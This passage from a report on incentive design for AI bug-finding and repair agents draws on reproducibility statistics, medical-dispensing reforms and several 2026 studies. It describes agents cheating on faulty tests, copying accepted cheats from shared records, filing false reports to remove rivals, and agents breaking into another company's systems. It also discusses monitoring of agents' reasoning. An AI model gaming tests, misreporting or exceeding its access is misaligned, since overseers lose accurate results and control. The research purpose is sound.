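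Evidence from the tool itself still needs an outside check, as the Mythos report to curl showed. TestingCatalog also cites OpenAI's figures, in which human reviewers marked more than 70,000 Codex Security findings as fixed and software detected over 500,000 as fixed. The second figure is weak evidence that the findings were real, because software can also count an invented fault as fixed when somebody rewrites the code it referred to. A firmer standard would require the developer to run each reproduction in a clean copy before contacting a maintainer, and to name the oldest version in which the reproduction works.

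### Faults that don't appear on demand

A strict rule also excludes real problems, such as timing faults, in which two parts of a program run at once and the result depends on which finishes first. For example, if two guests book the hotel's last room at almost the same moment, the program may sell it twice. The fault might appear in one run in a hundred, or one in a thousand.

| Runs | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100 fault | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 fault |
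| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

A judge who runs the test once will reject an honest report of the first fault 99 times out of 100. The second half of the check is just as unreliable, because the test would usually pass even after a "fix" that did nothing.

The judge can't accept a test just because it fails now and then, since an agent could write one that fails at random. A test that fails at random half the time has a one in four chance of failing before the fix and passing after it. Requiring ten failures in a row before the fix and ten passes after it would cut that chance to about one in a million, but it would also reject real faults that appear in only 1 of 100 runs. Comparing failure rates works better. If the test fails about 10 times in 1,000 runs before the fix and never in 1,000 runs after it, the difference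 is very unlikely to be due to chance. At ten seconds per run, the 2,000 runs take about five and a half hours of computing.

Intermittent faults cause more trouble for provenance checks, which test whether a problem was there before. If a fault that appears in 1 of every 100 runs on average was already in the old version, the judge still has a 37 percent chance of seeing no failure in 100 runs of that version, and would then blame the agent for creating a bug it had honestly found. A six-step history search would need hundreds of runs at each step.

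DARPA's final included a milder case. One flaw in systemd, which manages background programs on many Linux computers, caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each proof 100 times by default, so they would have accepted a proof of this flaw. But Zhang and colleagues report that systems that tested their own proofs only once discarded valid ones. The scoring also encouraged such caution, because a proof that didn't reproduce lowered the system's accuracy.

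The benchmarks give little evidence of how many faults are lost this way. Shi and colleagues left out timing faults, which don't set off the sanitizers, and dropped flaws whose known proof didn't behave as expected. The high success rates therefore apply to faults that were already easy to reproduce. An agent rewarded only for reproducible faults would have good reason to concentrate on the same kind.

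A reporter can sometimes make a timing fault appear every time by adding a pause at the critical moment, such as between checking that a room is free and booking it. The judge then has to confirm that the pause changes only the timing. This method doesn't help an agent that has noticed two guests with the same room but doesn't understand the fault.

DARPA loosened the rule in another way. In the 2024 semifinal, a team could earn points for a patch only if it had also proved the flaw, which disadvantaged systems that were better at repairing flaws than finding them. In the final, a patch could score if anyone, including the organisers, had a proof. Three systems patched flaws in shadowsocks, a tool for getting around internet censorship, without their own proofs. A company could similarly accept an unproven report but withhold credit until a user, a tester or another agent reproduced the fault.

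To measure how many real faults go unreported under a strict rule, researchers could collect timing faults that maintainers have already repaired and hide the repairs. They could ask one group of agents to report anything they find and another to report only what they can reproduce, then count the real faults and false reports from each group.

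## Safeguards: separate roles and different payments

Reproductions and provenance checks make it harder for an agent to collect a reward for a problem it manufactured. An owner can also reduce the reward available for manufacturing problems by changing which agent does each job or how each job is rewarded. The hotel from the earlier example could use one agent to look for faults in its booking program, another to repair them and a third to judge the results.

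### What each split removes

| Arrangement | What it removes | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent reports and fixes, and another judges | Empty tickets that the agent approves for itself | Invented or inflated faults that fool the judge, and planted bugs |
| The fixer earns points per repair, and the reporter earns nothing | Faults that the reporter invents or inflates for gain | Bugs that the fixer plants or only half repairs |
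| The reporter earns points per accepted report, and the fixer earns nothing per repair | The fixer's reason to plant bugs or half repair them | Invented and inflated faults, and planted bugs if the reporter can change the code |
| The fixer earns points per repair and also decides which reports to accept | Reports that would fool only an outsider | Trivial reports, which the fixer gains by accepting |

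None of these arrangements stops honest false alarms. The safest is probably a reporter that receives no reward and can't change the code, together with a judge who checks whether the fixer caused the fault.

The two agents need separate rewards as well as separate jobs. Suppose the hotel trains its reporter and fixer together and gives each the team's total score. An invented fault that the fixer "repairs" then adds a point to both scores, so training favours false reports, just as it would if one agent did both jobs.

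### Doctors who sell the drugs they prescribe

Doctors in several Asian countries have long both prescribed and sold drugs, and some governments have tried to separate the two roles. In Beijing, hospitals responded to budget cuts by giving doctors a share of the sales they generated at the hospital pharmacy.

Currie, Lin and Meng (2014) tested the effect of such payments by sending doctors test patients with the symptoms of a viral sore throat, which doesn't call for antibiotics. Some patients indicated that they would buy their medicine at the hospital, and others that they would buy it elsewhere. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in 85 percent of visits when they stood to gain and in 14 percent when they didn't, according to *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, a review of such studies.

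About five sixths of the needless prescriptions therefore disappeared when doctors could not profit from them. A doctor might also be more careful when a patient plans to fill the prescription elsewhere, because an outside pharmacist could see it. But Currie and colleagues compared other versions of the visit and concluded that money mattered far more than what patients seemed to want. The remaining 14 percent must have had another cause, such as habit or error.

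National reforms have had smaller effects. South Korea banned doctors from dispensing drugs in 2000. *Prohibiting physicians from dispensing drugs reduces overall drug use and inappropriate prescribing* summarises a 2005 study by Park, Soumerai, Adams and colleagues, which covered 50,999 illnesses at 1,372 clinics before and after the ban. The share of patients with viral illnesses who received antibiotics fell from 80.8 to 72.8 percent. Among patients with bacterial illnesses, where antibiotics can help, the share fell from 91.6 to 89.7 percent.

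A before-and-after comparison can pick up other changes from around 2000, but a general decline in prescribing should have affected both kinds of illness about equally, and the proportional fall was nearly five times as large for viral ones. The ban seems to have removed mostly prescriptions that patients didn't need, though a great many of those remained. The antibiotic prescription rate for colds and similar infections fell from 72.9 percent in 2002 to 42.7 percent in 2013, but by then the government was also reviewing antibiotic use and publishing the results.

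The Korean reform was unpopular and expensive. In a 2008 survey, 87 percent of people said they would rather get their medicine where they saw the doctor. Over the first decade, pharmacists' dispensing fees made up 27 percent of all spending on medicines.

Taiwan began a similar reform in 1997 but let clinics keep selling drugs if they employed a pharmacist on site. Compared with cities that didn't yet have the rule, drug spending per visit was 12 to 36 percent lower at clinics without a pharmacist and almost unchanged at clinics with one. Total spending per visit didn't fall in either group.

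Chen, Gertler and Yang (2013), in *Moral Hazard and Economies of Scope in Physician Ownership*, estimated that doctors who owned a pharmacy prescribed 7.6 percent more drugs than those who didn't. More than half of the clinics already had a pharmacy on site, and close to 40 percent of the others opened one after the reform, so at least about 70 percent of clinics ended up exempt from the rule. Doctors who had lost their drug income also ordered more of the diagnostic services they could still profit from.

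Doctors also got around the rule by owning nominally separate "gateway" pharmacies. *Adverse pharmaceutical payment incentives and providers' behaviour* reports that these pharmacies' market share rose significantly after payments changed in 2002.

One argument for letting the same people diagnose and treat is that combining the two jobs can make care better or cheaper. Chen, Gertler and Yang looked for such benefits in patients with diabetes, high blood pressure and respiratory infections. They found no savings, no improvement in how reliably patients took their medicine, and no reduction in preventable complications. The argument may be stronger for software, because a second agent brought in to fix a problem has to read code that the first has already read.

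In their model, a clinic gets around the rule by opening a pharmacy if the extra profit per patient, multiplied by the number of patients, exceeds the fixed cost. For example, if a pharmacist costs $30,000 a year and each visit brings in an extra $2, the clinic needs more than 15,000 visits a year. A company that has to use separate agents for reporting and fixing problems faces almost no fixed cost, since it can start a second copy of the same model in seconds. If its contract still pays for each repair, the company can comply with that requirement and keep the incentive to create problems.

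### A channel for reporting broken tests

Coding agents sometimes discover that the grading is wrong, for instance when an automatic test rejects correct code. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) examined what agents do in this situation when they have a way to report the error. Eight models worked on nine programming problems whose tests had known defects, with five attempts at each problem in each set-up.

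Some set-ups gave the agent an escalation channel, a tool for reporting a concern to an independent authority instead of carrying on. Some gave it a written policy against gaming the tests. The table shows how often the agent cheated, as a percentage of the 360 runs in each set-up.

| | No policy | Written policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No channel | 23.6 | 9.7 |
| Escalation channel | 15.0 | 5.3 |

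The policy alone reduced cheating more than the channel alone, and the two together worked best. With both in place, six of the eight models stopped cheating completely, and only two Gemini models still cheated. A brief instruction in the prompt, without either measure, lowered the cheating rate only to 16.9 percent. Combining the measures didn't significantly change the cost or the number of problems the models solved.

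The prompt also told agents that reporting "is always preferable to gaming the tests", so the experiment can't separate the effect of the channel from the effect of this advice.

Agents filed 154 reports, and 153 of them named the actual defect. That is far better than curl's record, but agents had the channel only on defective problems. Gomez also ran nine problems with sound tests, but without the channel, so the experiment couldn't show how often agents would report a sound test as broken.

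Even a low rate of false alarms could make most of an agent's reports false. Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks, of which 100 have a broken test. With both measures, agents filed reports in 26.4 percent of runs, which would give about 26 true reports. If the agent also wrongly reported 2 percent of the 9,900 sound tests, it would file 198 false reports, and only 12 percent of all its reports would be true.

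Agents also earned nothing for their reports. In 797 runs, they voiced a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments, and in 14 percent of those runs they didn't identify the real defect. They may have filed formal reports mainly when they felt sure. A reward for each report would weaken that restraint.

### Reports that remove a competitor

Agents can also gain from reporting others without being paid for it. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated markets in which agents competed for customers and could report each other for breaking the rules. In the simplest version, any report removed the reported agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the simulation.

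Half the agents ran on a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which had anything to do with the markets. In contests between advertisers and between chatbot services, these agents filed many false reports, though nobody had trained them to, and the system removed well-behaved agents nearly as fast as badly behaved ones.

The same model mostly filed accurate reports in a third simulation, in which agents shared a fishing lake. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that an advertiser benefits from removing any rival, while a fishing agent benefits most from removing those that overfish. If a company made two coding agents compete for tickets and also review each other's work, the agents would be in the advertisers' position, because each could gain by reporting faults in the other's sound code.

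### Does a model go easy on its own work?

If the reporter, fixer and judge are copies of one model, the judge might favour work that resembles its own. In a relevant experiment from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed 172 programs in which other copies of it had cheated to pass a faulty test, and it approved one.

This is fairly strong evidence against leniency towards obvious cheating. But the instructions forbade this kind of cheating, so the reviewer had a clear rule to apply. Deciding whether a repair was necessary or a bug was serious takes much more judgement. PROBE's panel of models, most of which were judging some of their own findings, confirmed a larger share of the findings than the human checker did. But the human checked a smaller sample and was often unsure, so the gap may have nothing to do with favouritism.

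A judge can't favour its own solutions if it writes the rules before seeing any. Gomez gave Claude Fable 5 only the problem statements and had it write programs that decided whether solutions were correct, although Fable was also one of the eight models in the experiment. GLM-5.2, another company's model that took no part in the experiment, then wrote its own rules from the same statements. The two sets of rules produced no genuine disagreement in 424 disputed runs.

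To test leniency directly, researchers could give a judge the same bug reports twice, labelled once as its own model's work and once as another model's. They should also include unlabelled reports, because a model may recognise its own style.

### Cheating that spreads

A strict judge doesn't necessarily keep other agents from copying what it rejects. In Vaid's experiments, one test in each programming problem was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions not to cheat, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated.

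Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Later experiments changed only the label on the cheat. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, 68 percent of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96 percent.

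The strict reviewer didn't solve the problem either. It rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents (34 percent) that saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat.

Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may treat the label as permission, or they may learn from the record a method that passes when every honest attempt fails. Both probably contribute, because changing the label altered behaviour when the method was the same, but many agents also copied a method that they knew the judge had rejected.

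The judge's stated rule could start the cheating even when agents saw no example of it. When agents working alone read that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and did not read that sentence. A ticket scheme's published payment rule might have a similar effect.

Warnings from honest teammates helped much more if they came before the judge accepted anything. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the teammate's cheat had no label, and 82 percent cheated when it was marked as accepted. Cheating also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat.

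Agents carried the habit of cheating over to new work only in some conditions. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on the next problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. In networks of 256 agents, a single planted cheater set off cheating that spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next.

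These agents were passing faulty tests, not making up bugs. Still, an issue tracker is also a shared record, and an agent that reads it can see which tickets earned points. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Deleting rejected work from the record might also help, but Vaid hasn't tested that.

### Paying for something else

In the two-state model, rewarding the agent for every step in which the system works made sabotage unprofitable. The main drawback in practice is that this reward discourages change. Suppose the hotel's agent earns 100 points a month and loses 5 for every fault that guests run into. If a useful new feature will probably cause two faults, the agent can expect to lose 10 points, so it gains by arguing against the feature. The hotel would have to reward new features separately. It would also need someone other than the agent to count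 the faults, since the agent gains if guests' complaints get lost.

Another option is to reward agents for abstaining when they should. Gomez reports that OpenAI has proposed training graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. It made the proposal after agents in one of its cybersecurity tests met impossible tasks and broke into another company's systems.

This reward can make agents lazy. Suppose a working repair and a correct abstention each earn 1 point, and 65 percent of attempts to repair a real bug succeed. The table shows how many points three kinds of agent would earn per 100 tickets, assuming that agents that check whether a bug is real are always right.

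| What the agent does | Half the bugs are real | A tenth are real | A tenth are real, and a wrong abstention costs 1 point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always edits | 32.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Always abstains | 50 | 90 | 80 |
| Checks first | 82.5 | 96.5 | 96.5 |

When few bugs are real, checking all 100 tickets gains an agent only 6.5 points over abstaining blindly, so it may skip the checks. The penalty for wrong abstentions raises the gain to 16.5 points. An owner can apply both rewards only to tickets whose correct answer is known. One way to get such tickets is to mix old reports of repaired bugs into the agent's work, as FixedBench did. The agent also mustn't earn abstention points on its own tickets, or it could open thousands of empty ones and correctly report that nothing is wrong.

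A deposit works like the penalty for rejected bug bounty reports, except that the reporter pays first and gets the money back if the report is good. Stenberg discussed a refundable fee in *Death by a thousand slops*. He expected it to slow the flood of bad reports but thought it a rather hostile step for an open project. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting it, and he considered handling money a burden in itself. Another problem is that a project that keeps forfeited deposits earns money by rejecting reports.

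Reporters can also stake something other than money. Ye and Steinhardt tried removing any agent whose report a checker rejected. This did very well against agents instructed to abuse the reporting system, but in one contest it did worse than removing agents at random, because well-behaved agents and the checker both sometimes make mistakes.

Their most reliable method lowers a reporter's influence instead. A reporter with $v$ confirmed reports and $f$ false ones has the reputation

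$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + k(1 + 2 + \dots + f)}$$

so each false report costs more than the one before. The method came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of market and opponent that they simulated. The table compares it, with $k = 3$, to a simpler version in which every report counts equally.

| Reporter's record | Equal weights | Escalating penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reports yet | 0.67 | 0.67 |
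| 9 right, 1 wrong | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 5 right, 5 wrong | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 90 right, 10 wrong | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| 900 right, 100 wrong | 0.90 | 0.06 |

The escalating penalty quickly silences a reporter that is wrong half the time. Over a longer period, it also silences one that is right nine times out of ten, which would be an excellent record at curl. This mattered little in the simulations, which lasted only 15 rounds, but a real project would have to stop counting old mistakes after a while.

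An owner could also delay the reward and cancel it if the fault returns. In the two-state model, suppose a repair earns its point only after the system has worked for ten further steps. A repair that fails by the next step then earns nothing. An agent that breaks the system, repairs it and waits out the ten steps before starting again still earns

$$\frac{0.9^{11}}{1 - 0.9^{12}} \approx 0.44$$

compared with 4.74 without the delay and 0 for leaving the system alone. The delay thus stops bad repairs but only slows sabotage, unless the judge uses the time to find out who caused the fault.

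Delayed rewards also require a recipient that still exists when they arrive. In Su's model of long-lived agents, future rewards influence an agent more if it keeps its identity and memory. In a simulation, a wider scheme that combined audits with resources earned through verified work cut the rate of gaming from 0.333 to 0.115. But Su built the response to incentives into the simulated agents, so this shows only that the scheme is coherent. Most current training scores an attempt soon after it ends and couldn't easily wait three months to see whether a repair lasts, but a company that pays another company for an agent's work could wait that long.

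Removing the reward for each report or repair takes away an agent's strategic reason to manufacture problems, but it doesn't remove any habit of making unnecessary repairs. The agents in FixedBench edited working code without any reward for it.

### Losing real reports along with false ones

Smaller rewards may also discourage people and agents from reporting real problems. Gomez's results suggest that unpaid agents often leave their concerns out of their answers. Across all the set-ups, including the one with only a brief instruction, agents voiced a concern in their reasoning or comments in 44 percent of runs but mentioned a problem in their submitted answer in only 12 percent.

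An owner can learn of many faults that agents leave out by monitoring their reasoning and comments, without rewarding them for reports. In the 720 runs with an escalation channel, this monitoring identified the true defect in 38.2 percent of cases, and adding the formal reports raised the figure to 48.3 percent. Monitoring would become less reliable if the agents' reward depended on what they wrote in their reasoning and comments, because training could then teach them to hide or invent concerns.

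Losing some real reports matters less if a smaller reward also drives away many false ones. By the middle estimate, curl's team spent roughly $3,500 worth of time reading reports in 2025 for each real vulnerability they contained. If a smaller reward reduced real and false reports by the same proportion, the project would benefit only if the average real report was worth less than about $3,500. Finding a single serious flaw in software as widely used as curl is probably worth far more.

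The Korean ban reduced needless prescriptions much more than useful ones, so it did better than an equal cut to both. A bounty program could aim for the same result by paying only for serious flaws. But reporters would then earn nothing for a minor flaw and the whole bounty for a serious one, so they would have more reason to exaggerate. Somebody with no stake in the payment would have to decide how serious each flaw is.
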